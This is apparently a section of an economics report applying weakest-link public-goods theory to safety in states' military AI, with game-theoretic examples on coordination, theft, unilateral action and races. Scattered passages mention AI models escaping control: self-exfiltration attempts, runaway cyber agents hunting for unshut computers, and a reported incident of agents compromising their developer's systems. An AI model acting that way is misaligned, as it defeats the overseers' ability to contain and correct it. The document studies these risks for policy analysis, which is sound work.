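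The rest of the theory gives several reasons to doubt that this account is complete. If it were, diplomacy on military AI would be fairly easy. Governments would need to reassure one another that all were at the agreed level, but no one would need to punish a state for falling short, since falling short would hurt that state most.

### Duty in a disaster

Researchers have found for decades that people in an emergency seldom panic and commonly help one another. Hirshleifer thought his island example helped explain this, because danger can change people's situation without necessarily making them kinder. Someone who skips a shift of voluntary work on an ordinary day saves the effort and reduces a large total only slightly. But someone who abandons their stretch of a failing dyke floods the whole island, including their own house, so duty and self-interest call for the same action.

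The evidence on how disasters affect generosity is mixed. *Property Damage and Exposure to Other People in Distress* reports experiments with the same 164 people in Vanuatu before and after Cyclone Pam in 2015. They played variants of the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to share something with another. After the cyclone, the participants were generally less generous, both to their own group and to outsiders. Researchers writing on ProMarket, an economics website, found that disasters can raise or lower cooperation depending on how local groups deal with one another.

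Neither finding quite tests Hirshleifer's argument, which requires people to see that everyone's safety, including their own, depends on what they do. A dictator game measures kindness instead, because the giver's own safety does not depend on what the other person does. An islander can see the water and the gap in the dyke, but a defence ministry can't see a rival's test records, and nothing warns it that its own safety level is the lowest. Any solidarity the weakest link produces is therefore likelier to appear during a catastrophe than in the years when states could still prevent one. This is an inference, since Hirshleifer was writing about people, not states.

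### Reaching the best equilibrium

The encouraging results in the comparison with summation all assumed that A and B settle at 3. Hirshleifer considered this the reasonable outcome because both states prefer it to every lower level. Varian argued for it by supposing that the states move in turn, with the second seeing the first's choice. If A goes first, it knows that B will match any level up to 3 but go no higher. A chooses 3 because a higher level would waste money and a lower one would leave both states worse off, and B matches it. If B goes first, it also chooses 3, and A matches it.

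The argument depends on the second state being able to see the first one's choice, but military safety is hard to see. An air force may announce a year of testing and cut it to a month, and the most important testing happens on classified systems, so each state has to guess the other's level of safety.

Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be at level 3 or level 1. Any safety B adds above level 1 then has only an even chance of helping, so its expected gain from a further unit falls from 6 to 3 and it stops at 1.5. In general, if B gives A a probability p of being at 3 rather than 1, B's best level is 3p, or 1 if that is higher. A may suspect that B has such doubts and lower its own level in turn, even though neither state has become more reckless or less afraid of a catastrophe. Cornes and Hartley noted that laboratory experiments have not supported the idea that people settle on the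 equilibrium that is best for all.

They also found a theoretical reason for doubt. The formula that covers both weaker-link and weakest-link goods usually has only one equilibrium in each weaker-link case. If the parties are identical, that equilibrium ends up below the best weakest-link equilibrium as the rule approaches the pure weakest link, and it falls further as the number of parties grows.

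Two equal states, each gaining 8 per unit of global safety, show why. The formula gives each a weight of one-half. When both are at the same level, neither alone is the weakest, so a unit added by one raises global safety by only half a unit. That is worth 4 to the state that adds it, so each stops at 2, although the best level for both is 4. The result is the same however close the rule comes to the pure weakest link, as long as it does not reach it. With ten equal states and weights of one-tenth, each stops at 0.4. These calculations apply Cornes and Hartley's method to the invented states. They suggest that the mild underprovision of the pure case is fragile, because if careful states' efforts still count for a little, half the benefit can be lost, as under summation.

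### States with unequal stakes

If A and B settle at 3, they are still short of the best joint level. If they moved from 3 to 4, A would gain another 3 units and B would lose 1. Hirshleifer pointed out in his 1985 correction that between the two preferred levels, one party can gain only if the other loses. B already has the level it wants, so the rule gives it no reason to go higher.

A treaty does not solve this by itself. Caparrós and Finus modelled countries that first choose whether to join an agreement, and whose members then set their safety levels jointly. If the countries prefer different levels and don't pay each other, any agreement that would raise the level above what it would be without one breaks down, because it has to include the least interested country, which does better outside. For example, B gets 8 if A and B sign a treaty at level 4, but 9 if it leaves. A could afford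 to pay B to stay, so allowing payments changes the result.

A state may prefer a low level of safety because safety is expensive for it, even if it cares about preventing catastrophe. Varian showed that the outcome depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefits to costs, so high costs have the same effect as small stakes. A state that gains 10 per unit, as A does, but whose costs are two-thirds higher than A's at every level, also stops at 3.

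More fielding states make matters worse when the states differ. If a state C joins that gains 2 per unit and therefore stops at 1, the best joint level falls from 4 to 3, but the best equilibrium falls from 3 to 1 and A's net gain falls from 21 to 9. Varian found that a weakest-link system likewise becomes less reliable as more parties with different costs join, because the worst of a large group is usually worse than the worst of a small one. If this carries over to military AI, each new fielding state can lower the best equilibrium but cannot raise it.

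### When each state knows only its own costs

So far A and B have each known what safety costs the other. Defence economists have long applied Hirshleifer's rules to problems where states are unlikely to know this. *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics* (Sandler 2006) applies them to alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and shows that policy should differ greatly from one rule to another. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg 2011) addresses secrecy. It opens with two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to whichever source is less well guarded. Each country has its own intelligence about the threat and its own other uses for the money.

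In the model, every party benefits equally from the public good, but each knows only its own cost of supplying it. Every party supplying nothing is always an equilibrium. Even the best equilibrium is inefficient, although the parties are alike before they learn their costs. If all costs were known, a party would supply the good until the last unit was worth only what it cost. When costs are private, a party can't be sure that the others will supply as much as it does. Its last unit helps only if they do, so it multiplies that unit's value by the probability that they will.

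In one of their cases, two parties have costs between 0 and 1, and low costs are more common than high ones: the chance that a party's cost is below c is the square root of c. Each party gets a benefit of G − G²/2 from an amount G of the good. A party with a cost of 0.25 would like a level of 0.75. But there is only an even chance that the other party's cost is as low, so it acts as though its own cost were 0.5 and supplies 0.5. By their formula, the average amount of the good is one-third. If each party knew both costs and they chose the best equilibrium, the average would be one-half. When costs are close to evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average falls almost to zero, but it would still be about one-third if costs were known.

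In the 2011 model, talking helps if the parties can tell each other their exact costs before choosing. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and they do as well as if the costs had been public. If they can say only whether conditions are favourable, honesty by all of them is not an equilibrium, presumably because each wants the others to aim high. The published version, *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg 2019), confirms that talk may be useless if the messages are too crude.

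No one has applied the model to military AI, but the same difficulty arises there. A government that disclosed exactly what it would give up for safety would reveal how many months it would lose by testing longer and which missions it would have to drop. Armed forces hide these things from rivals. Governments usually offer one another a general assurance that they take safety seriously, which is closer to the crude message than to the exact one.

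### The last country to eradicate a disease

*Global Disease Eradication* (Barrett, 2003) shows that coordination can fail even in disease eradication. A disease dies out in a country when the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so eradication requires about 83% of people in every country to be immune.

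In Barrett's model, an unvaccinated person's risk depends on how many people lack immunity at home and, to a varying extent, abroad. Under some conditions there are two equilibria in which all countries act alike. In one, they all vaccinate enough to hold the disease down and continue forever. In the other, they all reach the critical level of vaccination and can then stop. So far this resembles A and B, with a bad equilibrium and a good one.

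But eradication can be worth more to the world than it costs and still not be an equilibrium. When every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one can rid the whole world of it, but it weighs only its own gain. It also has less reason to act, because fewer infections now arrive from abroad. Barrett concluded that in such cases countries need an enforceable agreement.

His later chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives a simple test for when every other country has eliminated the disease. If eliminating it is then in the last country's interest, though it was not while the disease was still abroad, the countries are in a coordination game. If eliminating it is still not in that country's interest, although all would be better off with the disease gone, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

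Barrett thought coordination should have been enough to eradicate smallpox, and this seems right. By the figures in his chapter, about $100 million of extra spending over some ten years saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Even so, some poor countries couldn't pay for their share, and Barrett recounted that the campaign nearly failed for lack of money. The World Health Organization passed an early budget of $50,000 for each country that needed a programme by only two votes, and for the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

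Each of the two testing programmes costs 3, and both together are worth 4 to each state. The type of game depends on k, the value of one programme alone to each state. If the other state tests, a state gets 1 by testing and k by not testing. If k is below 1, it tests too, and the game is one of coordination. If k is above 1, the other state's programme protects it well enough that it has no reason to test, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The weakest-link rule puts k at 0, and the summation rule puts it at 2.

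Even after all the other fielding states have raised their safety, the last careless one has some reason to coordinate by raising its own. A state that starts a nuclear exchange by mistake is likely to be the first target of the reply, so it has a great deal to lose from its own failure. But the other states' precautions also protect it from the effects of its carelessness. If every rival double-checks its warnings, a false alarm in the careless state is less likely to set off a launch elsewhere. If networks around the world are well patched, a runaway cyber agent does less damage and has fewer places from which to return. These precautions make the world safer, but they also give the careless state less reason to improve.

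Determining which effect is larger would require evidence about particular systems, and no source cited here measures it. Coordination is less likely to be enough in two cases. First, if careful testing reduces a state's military advantage, that loss adds to the 3 units. If the total exceeds 4, the state stays careless even when k is zero. Second, if the last state is unlike the others, it may lose by becoming careful even when the world gains, as B does at level 4. Barrett's chapter treats such unequal cases separately because threats alone don't settle them and payments are needed.

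### Limiting the damage instead

A state in A's position wants more safety than it can get. At a common level of 3, another unit spent on prevention at home brings A no benefit, and Barrett's chapter suggests that A will spend the money on limiting the harm from a catastrophe instead. His example is a bioterrorist attack, where a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own prevention and cannot rely on the others to stop an attack, so he argued that countries are likely to spend less on prevention and more on measures that limit the harm, such as stockpiling vaccines.

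The economist Michael Brooks of the University of Tasmania made a similar objection to Hirshleifer's island itself. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, he observed that nothing on Anarchia stops a farmer from building a dyke around the whole of their own plot. If two people share a square island equally, each has a coast two side-lengths long and a boundary three side-lengths long. Whoever wants more protection can pay for three lengths and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour then builds only along the coast and uses the inner wall for free, the island has five lengths of dyke where a shared ring would need four. The inner wall is wasteful, and the free riding that the weakest-link rule had removed returns.

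Brooks had similar doubts about other stock examples. Convoys left ships with engine trouble behind, and fast liners like the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing. He granted that the theory holds where people can't protect themselves separately, but thought such cases rare. He is right about the island as Hirshleifer described it. His argument narrows the cases where the matching result applies, without challenging the result itself.

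Whether a state can protect itself from another's AI failure depends on the failure. Offline backups and spare control systems would help against a runaway cyber agent. Food stocks would help a little against the collapse of trade after a nuclear war, but a state can do much less about fallout.

Spending on such walls can also lower the common level. Suppose B builds enough reserves that a unit of global safety is worth 4 to it instead of 6. B's preferred level then drops from 3 to 2, the best equilibrium drops with it, and A's net gain falls from 21 to 16. The numbers are invented and Barrett did not make this argument, but the example shows that one state's efforts to protect itself can leave others worse off.

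States may also spend too little on limiting damage. A national vaccine stockpile protects the country that paid for it, but much of what would limit an AI catastrophe, such as the capacity to detect and shut down a system spreading across borders, would protect everyone. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that robustness against AI failures is a public good. Its benefits spread across many parties, while the costs fall on those who slow their development, deploy more narrowly or pay for standby capacity. Free riding, which Hirshleifer's rule removes from prevention, can therefore return in efforts to limit damage.

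## Does the least careful state really set the risk?

The matching result holds only if the lowest safety level alone determines everyone's protection. Blomquist and colleagues, like Zeng and colleagues, base that premise on the danger that one country's lapse could pose to all. That danger can exist even if safety is not a weakest-link good. If ten states each have some chance of causing a catastrophe, each one adds to the total risk that everybody faces. Safety is a weakest-link good only if, given the worst state's risk, the other nine states' risks make no difference to the total.

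### Separate risks nearly add up

Let pᵢ be the chance that state i's military AI causes a global catastrophe over some period, say ten years. Suppose the failures are independent, so that a failure in one state makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The world gets through the period only if every state does, and the chance of that is a product:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

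If a careful state has a risk of 1% and a careless one has a risk of 10%, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%, so the total risk is 10.9%. The weakest-link formula gives a close estimate of 10%, but it gives the wrong value for each state's precautions. Halving the careful state's risk lowers the total by 0.45 percentage points, while the formula gives zero. Halving the careless state's risk lowers the total by 4.95 points.

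The careless state can lower the total risk more mainly because it has ten times as much risk to remove. Taking one percentage point off its risk lowers the total by 0.99 points, only slightly more than the 0.9 points gained by taking one point off the careful state's risk. In general, taking a point off one state's risk lowers the total by one point multiplied by the chance that no other state causes a catastrophe. When all the risks are small, that chance is close to one, and safety behaves much like a summation good.

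Economists who model AI catastrophes build this in. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) both use a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up exactly, both over time and across states. A hazard of 1% a month comes to 0.12 over a year, or a chance of about 11%. On this scale the careful state contributes about 0.010 and the careless one 0.105, and the sum of 0.115 converts back to a chance of 10.9%. The real values are unknown, since, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes, nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

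If the risks from each state add up, free riding returns. Gan illustrates how much this can matter with a model in which three AI companies choose how fast to develop, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. To separate free riding from the race, Gan removes the reward for arriving first. The companies still run a 12% chance of catastrophe when they act separately, compared with 6% under a common rule that serves their joint interest. The doubling is more informative than either percentage, because the model describes companies rather than states and its calibration assumes that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe three times out of four.

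If the careless state's risk is 90% and the careful state's is 1%, the total is 90.1%. Halving the careful state's risk lowers the total by only 0.05 percentage points, because nine times out of ten the other state would cause a catastrophe anyway. This is close to weakest-link behaviour. Many moderately careless states can have a similar effect to one reckless state. If nine other states each have a risk of 10%, a state that cuts its own risk by one percentage point lowers the total by only 0.39 points.

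The two testing programmes discussed earlier each cost 3. Together they were worth 4 to each state, and one alone was worth k. Suppose an untested state has a risk p and a tested one has none. Testing by both states lowers the total risk by 2p − p², and testing by one lowers it by p − p², so k = 4(1 − p)/(2 − p). At a risk of 10%, k is about 1.9, almost the summation value of 2, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a coordination game only when k is below 1, which requires p to be above two-thirds, a very high risk to attribute to a single state's untested military AI.

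### Other people's carelessness as a reason for one's own

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies the general form of this problem through airlines deciding whether to screen checked baggage. An airline can lose a plane to a bomb it accepted itself or to one in a bag transferred from another airline, as Pan Am did over Lockerbie in 1988. Screening prevents only the first kind of loss. Let p be the chance that an unscreened airline accepts a bomb that destroys its own plane, q the chance that it accepts one that destroys the other airline's plane, and L the loss. If the other airline screens, screening is worth pL. If the other airline does not, screening is worth only pL(1 − q), because a transferred bomb might destroy the plane anyway.

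In their example p is 10%, q is 20% and L is 1,000, so screening is worth 100 to an airline if the other airline screens and 80 if it doesn't. Screening costs 95, so each airline screens only if the other does. In one equilibrium both airlines screen and pay 95 each, and in the other neither screens and each expects to lose 280.

A bomb in a bag destroys only one plane, while a virus on one computer can infect the whole network. With the same numbers and nine unprotected others, protection is therefore still worth about 82 to an airline but only about 13 to the owner of a networked computer, and the latter value falls towards zero as the network grows. Kunreuther and Heal concluded that where one compromised party can contaminate all the others, no party can be sure that protection is worthwhile regardless of what the others do. A global AI catastrophe resembles the network case, since one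 failure affects everyone.

Their method also shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose two identical states face the same loss from a catastrophe, and testing removes a state's own risk entirely. A failure in either state always reaches both, so q equals p. The table gives the cost of testing as a share of that loss.

| What the states face | Untested risk of 10% | Untested risk of 90% |
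|---|---|---|
| Testing pays whatever the other does | Cost below 9% | Cost below 9% |
| Coordination game: testing pays only if the other tests | 9% to 10% | 9% to 90% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: testing pays jointly but not alone | 10% to 19% | 90% to 99% |
| Testing is not worth it even jointly | Above 19% | Above 99% |

When the risk is small, one state's carelessness changes the other's choice only within a very narrow range, and the range that produces a prisoner's dilemma is nine times as wide. When the risk is large, coordination takes up most of the full range.

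The size of the risk also affects whether a careful state and a careless one can coexist, which they cannot do in the weakest-link game. Kunreuther and Heal found that one party may protect itself while the other does not, provided their costs of protection differ by at least pqL, where p and q are the risks and L is the loss. With risks of 10% that gap is 1% of the loss, and with risks of 90% it is 81%. A defence ministry that keeps testing thoroughly beside a careless rival may therefore be acting in its own interest. If it cut back whenever a rival did, that would suggest it either thought the rival's risk was already very high or had some motive other than fear of catastrophe.

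The discouraging effect also depends on what an actor gives up for safety. An airline pays for its scanners whether or not a bomb gets through. In Gan's model, a company that slows down gives up only a later payout, which a catastrophe would wipe out anyway. Another company's recklessness therefore reduces the expected loss from caution as much as the benefit, and by Gan's formula it leaves the choice unchanged. Military safety involves both kinds of sacrifice. A state pays its engineers out of this year's budget, but when it delays a system it loses only an advantage it would have had later. A reckless rival is therefore a better excuse for cutting spending on safety engineers than for rushing the system.

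Varian also analyzed systems whose reliability depends on total effort. If each unit of effort has a constant cost, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else does none. He noted that many real systems mix this rule with others. In his total-effort case, reliability rises as more people join, because the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. Separate AI risks differ because a state that starts to field dangerous AI adds a new source of risk along with its effort. Ten careful states with a risk of 1% each have a total risk of 9.6%, and twenty have 18.2%.

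### When one event tests every state

Anarchia's protection equals its lowest dyke because a single sea surrounds the island. A storm hits the whole coast at once and at the same height, so any storm that would top the high dykes also tops the low one. If each farmer faced separate storms on separate days, a good dyke would be worth improving even beside a bad one. Likewise, safety from military AI equals that of the least careful state only if something tests every state at once or seeks out the weakest.

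The least careful state can set the risk when the danger is theft. Suppose two states hold equally powerful models, and a thief wants a copy of either to use in a way that would cause a global catastrophe. An attempt would succeed 1% of the time against the careful state and 10% of the time against the careless one. A thief who knows this and tries once will choose the careless state, so the risk is 10%, and better security in the careful state would not reduce it. Barbieri and Malueg model two countries in this position, guarding weapons against a common enemy. Kunreuther and Heal discussed a burglar who avoids a house with a visible alarm and robs the neighbour instead. The alarm's owner escapes that loss, but a state with well-guarded computers would still suffer a catastrophe caused by a model stolen elsewhere.

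The least careful state sets the risk only if the thief knows which state has weaker guards and tries only that one. A thief who can't tell and picks a state at random succeeds 5.5% of the time, and both states' precautions affect the risk. If the thief tries both states in turn, the product rule applies again. Security services hide their defences and foreign intelligence agencies are patient, so theft by states probably falls between these cases.

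A flaw shared by several states can also make overall safety exactly equal to that of the least careful state. Suppose two states use the same model, which has a hidden fault of unknown severity. The careful state's checks fail only in the worst 1% of cases, and the careless state's in the worst 10%. Any fault bad enough to get past the careful state also gets past the careless one, so the total risk is 10%, and the careful state again gains nothing by improving its checks.

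| How a failure comes about | Total risk | If the careful state halves its risk | If the careless state halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state fails separately, or a thief tries both | 10.9% | Falls by 0.45 points | Falls by 4.95 points |
| A thief picks the less guarded state, or one flaw tests both | 10% | No change | Falls by 5 points |
| A thief picks a state at random | 5.5% | Falls by 0.25 points | Falls by 2.5 points |

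Shared suppliers make the shared flaw plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the warning that heavy dependence on a few large providers could spread failures through many AI systems at once. A similar failure occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The American armed forces buy models from four companies, and the UK AISI investigation found similar lapses in models from several developers. Rival militaries mostly use different suppliers, which keeps their failures partly separate. Models with published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, could reduce that separation because both sides of a conflict could run the same one.

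Varian's notes on adversaries suggest that the weakest holder of an AI model need not be perfectly secure. He considers one attacker and one defender, with the outcome depending on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost of effort is lower relative to what it has at stake than the attacker's cost is relative to the prize, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. Applied to several holders, a case Varian did not consider, this means that the security of the least guarded copy matters only until that copy costs more to steal than it is worth to the attacker.

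Few holders have probably reached that point for the most powerful models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists theft and accidental leaks among the ways organisations could lose control of dangerous systems. In the 2026 incident described earlier, OpenAI's own agents compromised parts of its systems, but they acted from inside, which would be harder for a foreign thief. None of the sources cited here includes a count of model weight thefts by states, and a successful theft might never become public.

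An escaped model needs only one country where it can rent or seize computers without anyone shutting it off, and it can keep trying until it finds one. Everyone's defences affect how quickly it finds a refuge, but whether it finds one at all depends mostly on the worst-defended networks.

### The most optimistic government decides

Some decisions take effect if any one actor makes them. In 1859 the Australian grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, which multiplied into a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same and had not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a bias that arises even when everyone means well. In their model, several agents each judge, with some random error, whether an action would do good. The action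 goes ahead if anyone approves of it, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate. In one of their examples, twenty countries are able to cool the planet by spraying particles into the air, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it.

If each of N agents has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the action would do harm of size 1 and the agents' estimates of that harm are typically off by the same amount. A single agent wrongly approves about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, yet the chance of a mistake rises as more states become able to do something dangerous, even if their judgment is as good as before.

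That formula is the product rule again. Once all the governments have made their estimates, only the most optimistic one matters, as in a weakest-link good. Nobody knows beforehand which government that will be, so better judgment by any of them helps. If one of the four halves its chance of error, the combined chance of error drops from about 50% to 45%. All the governments can also judge more carefully without a treaty. In one worked case, a lone agent would act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1.

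Publishing a model's weights fits this account better than fielding a weapon. A second state that fields a dangerous system adds a second risk, but little changes when a second developer publishes an equivalent model, because anyone who wanted one already has it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that releases a model with biological abilities because it thinks the benefits outweigh the danger, so the least risk-averse group decides for everyone. A company can monitor, update or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that once the weights are public, others can copy, modify and redeploy them without constraint.

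A race can make it seem that AI will be deployed if any one competitor chooses to deploy it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. A catastrophe harms both sides equally whichever one causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Tan concludes that making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race. This result assumes that each rival expects the other to press ahead by default and that the danger is the same whoever deploys. If each side's system has its own separate chance of failing, a state that holds back removes one of the two risks, which gives it some reason for restraint.

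### Power counts as well as care

So far this report has treated each state's risk as given, as though it depended only on how careful the state is. It also depends on how many dangerous systems the state runs. Suppose a careful leader runs 50 such systems, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless laggard runs two, each with a 1% chance. The leader's total risk is 4.9%, and the laggard's is 2%. Halving the risk of each of the leader's systems would therefore prevent more risk than halving the risk of each of the laggard's.

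This calculation treats the 50 systems as independent. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify the safety of their AI, calls that assumption naive. If a developer catches one system trying to copy itself out of the developer's control, it will probably watch the others more closely or switch them all off. Suppose there would be ten such attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, and the developer catches every failed one. If it ignored each warning, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds would be 65%. If it shut everything down after the first attempt, the chance would be 10%. States can learn from each other's near misses in this way only if they disclose them, so a military that classifies its own leaves other countries running systems with the same fault.

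In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms affect risk only through their capability. Two firms choose how quickly to develop, while a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and becomes more likely as that firm moves further above it. In one equilibrium, the leader pauses to let safety catch up while the follower keeps racing, because the follower's progress adds no danger until the follower is as capable as the leader. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

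In this model, the leader sets the risk, and a laggard's carelessness is harmless. This is still a weakest-link rule if each state's contribution is restraint, measured by how little capability it has built, because the leader has then restrained itself least. This fits oddly with the usual picture, in which rich, careful countries worry about the standards of poorer ones. But the model gives both firms the same safety threshold, so neither can be more careful than the other at a given level of capability.

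In Gan's hazard formula, hazard rises with a model's capability and with the speed of development, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The calibration assumes that an extra year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A state with a year's more safety research could then run systems that would otherwise be up to 2.8 times as dangerous as its less careful rival's before its risk passed the rival's. Whether the leader or the laggard is the greater danger therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is and what it has done with the lead.

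Safety work might even encourage the leader to take on more danger. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares AI developers to a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher, so she is hurt worse when she falls. Similarly, if safety measures only postpone the first serious failure, the system will be more powerful when it fails. An air force whose AI has made no serious mistakes for five years might well trust it with larger decisions. But the argument assumes that failure is inevitable, so it doesn't apply to measures that prevent the failure altogether or reveal the danger early enough for developers to turn back.

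Countries that lag in AI may also not stay behind. Zeng and colleagues argue that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading, and that open models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek have made it cheaper and easier to obtain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines what could happen if highly capable AI reached countries fighting smaller wars. Commanders short of time and people might field systems that had not been properly tested, or use AI to replace officials and staff officers they had lost. Outsiders would find it harder to notice a system slipping out of control in the confusion of war. The paper describes this as the most speculative part of its analysis, since it requires access to models that could slip out of control, and does not forecast when such access might come. If it does come, carelessness would start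 to matter in some states that had been too far behind to pose a risk.

### Containing someone else's failure

A loss of control becomes a global catastrophe only if nobody contains it. Suppose defences around the world stop 60% of the failures that would otherwise become catastrophes. The careful and careless states' combined risk falls from 10.9% to about 4.4%, and raising the defences' success rate to 80% halves that to 2.2%. With defences at 60%, the careful state would lower the total by only 0.36 percentage points if it eliminated its own risk. A careful state with a careless rival therefore has reason to turn to containment, as Barrett expected for bioterrorism.

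Part of this work, such as finding a reliable way to recognise and shut down a runaway agent, is a best-shot good. That encourages free riding, because in Varian's best-shot case, as in his total-effort case, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort.

How well a failure can be contained depends on how bad it is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control from public information, uses a three-level scale: harm that people can contain easily, severe damage that is hard but possible to contain, and a permanent loss that nobody can contain. Defence cannot help at the last level, and it helps little on the nuclear route, where a mistaken launch leaves other countries only minutes to react.

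Even a good defence may not reach everybody. Some defences need capable AI, and Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which sharing safety advances can also spread the capabilities behind them. A government that has built the best detector may therefore keep it from the careless state that most needs it. When the defence is a software fix, each system's owner also has to install it, so installation is closer to a weaker-link good, like the virus protection described earlier.

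Shared suppliers complicate defence too. If a state searches for runaway agents using the same model the agents run on, a flaw that let an agent escape might also keep the state from detecting it. A state that buys its AI from a different supplier may be best placed to contain the failure.

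## When carelessness brings a military advantage

In most of the games so far, a careless state only saved money. An armed force that skimps on safety may also gain a military advantage over a rival. A navy that skips six months of trials can deploy its autonomous submarines six months earlier, and a command that removes the human check from its targeting system can fire first.

Suppose two states each choose whether to be careful or careless with their military AI. Each state loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, and being careful lowers its result by 2. Under the weakest-link rule, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% whether one state or both are careless. A careless state also takes an advantage worth *a* from a careful rival, but two careless states gain nothing on each other. The table gives one state's expected result.

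| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | −2 | −12 − a |
| State is careless | −10 + a | −10 |

When *a* is 0, this is the matching problem without rivalry. Both careful (−2 each) and both careless (−10 each) are equilibria, because a state with a careful rival would lose 8 by becoming careless, and a state with a careless rival would lose 2 by taking care that protects nobody.

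A state that turns careless while its rival stays careful saves 2 and gains *a*, but its expected loss rises by 10. When *a* exceeds 8, each state therefore does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. At *a* = 9, a state that is careless alone gets −1 and its careful rival gets −21. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states turn careless, neither gains an advantage, and each gets −10 instead of the −2 it would get if both were careful.

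Two states that would both prefer mutual care can still end up careless when *a* is well below 8, because neither is sure enough that the other will be careful. If a state thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, it does better by being careful only if *q* is above (2 + *a*)/10. That threshold is 20% when *a* is 0, 60% when *a* is 4 and 90% when *a* is 7.

### What each state believes about the risk

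States act on the risk they believe carelessness brings. If a state believes that risk is *r* and its rival is careful, it expects to do better by being careless once the military advantage *a* exceeds 100r − 2. This threshold is 8 at a believed risk of 10%, 3 at 5% and 1 at 3%. Below 2%, the state thinks care isn't worthwhile even if its rival would match it.

The two states may disagree about the risk. Suppose *a* is 2, A believes the risk is 10% and B believes it is 3%. B is careless whatever A does. A would be careful if B were, but since B is careless, A expects a payoff of −14 from care and −10 from carelessness, so it is careless too. As in the unilateralist's curse, the more optimistic government decides for everyone, and here it also changes what the more pessimistic one does.

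Governments have little to base such beliefs on. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) recalls the fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said he would stop if the chance was higher than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision pure fantasy, because the real question was whether the physicists had the right model. The designers of an early American hydrogen bomb had the wrong model because they ignored the neutrons from one lithium isotope, and the bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had calculated.

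Part of the result changes if the risks are independent. If each careless state adds its own 10% risk, two careless states lose 19 each. When *a* is 0, care is then the better choice even against a careless rival, because a state loses 12 by being careful and 19 by being careless. Care remains the better choice whatever the rival does until *a* reaches 7, so below that point neither state has to trust the other to be careful. Mutual care still breaks down at 8, as before.

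### A contest on top of the weakest link

Polborn's paper has the published model closest to this game, although it covers dangerous technologies in general. Each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, for example how much an AI may do on its own. If the loosest setting passes a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe hits everyone. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and a looser setting improves a player's odds of winning it.

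A player that is stricter about safety than the least strict player protects nobody and lowers its own odds of winning, so it relaxes to match. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of safety, even if they value winning differently. The player that values winning most alone determines which safety levels can be equilibria. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if a small advantage in military strength is decisive enough.

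Polborn's formula gives the chance of catastrophe in the least dangerous equilibrium. Suppose two players would each accept up to a 9% risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into certain victory. If a setting 10% looser than the rival's wins 57% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is about 7%. If it wins 95% of the time, the chance is about 42%. Competition then leads both players to run a 42% risk for an even chance of winning, though neither would accept that risk for certain victory. Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule produces only mild underprovision, but this does not hold when a slightly looser setting gives such a large advantage.

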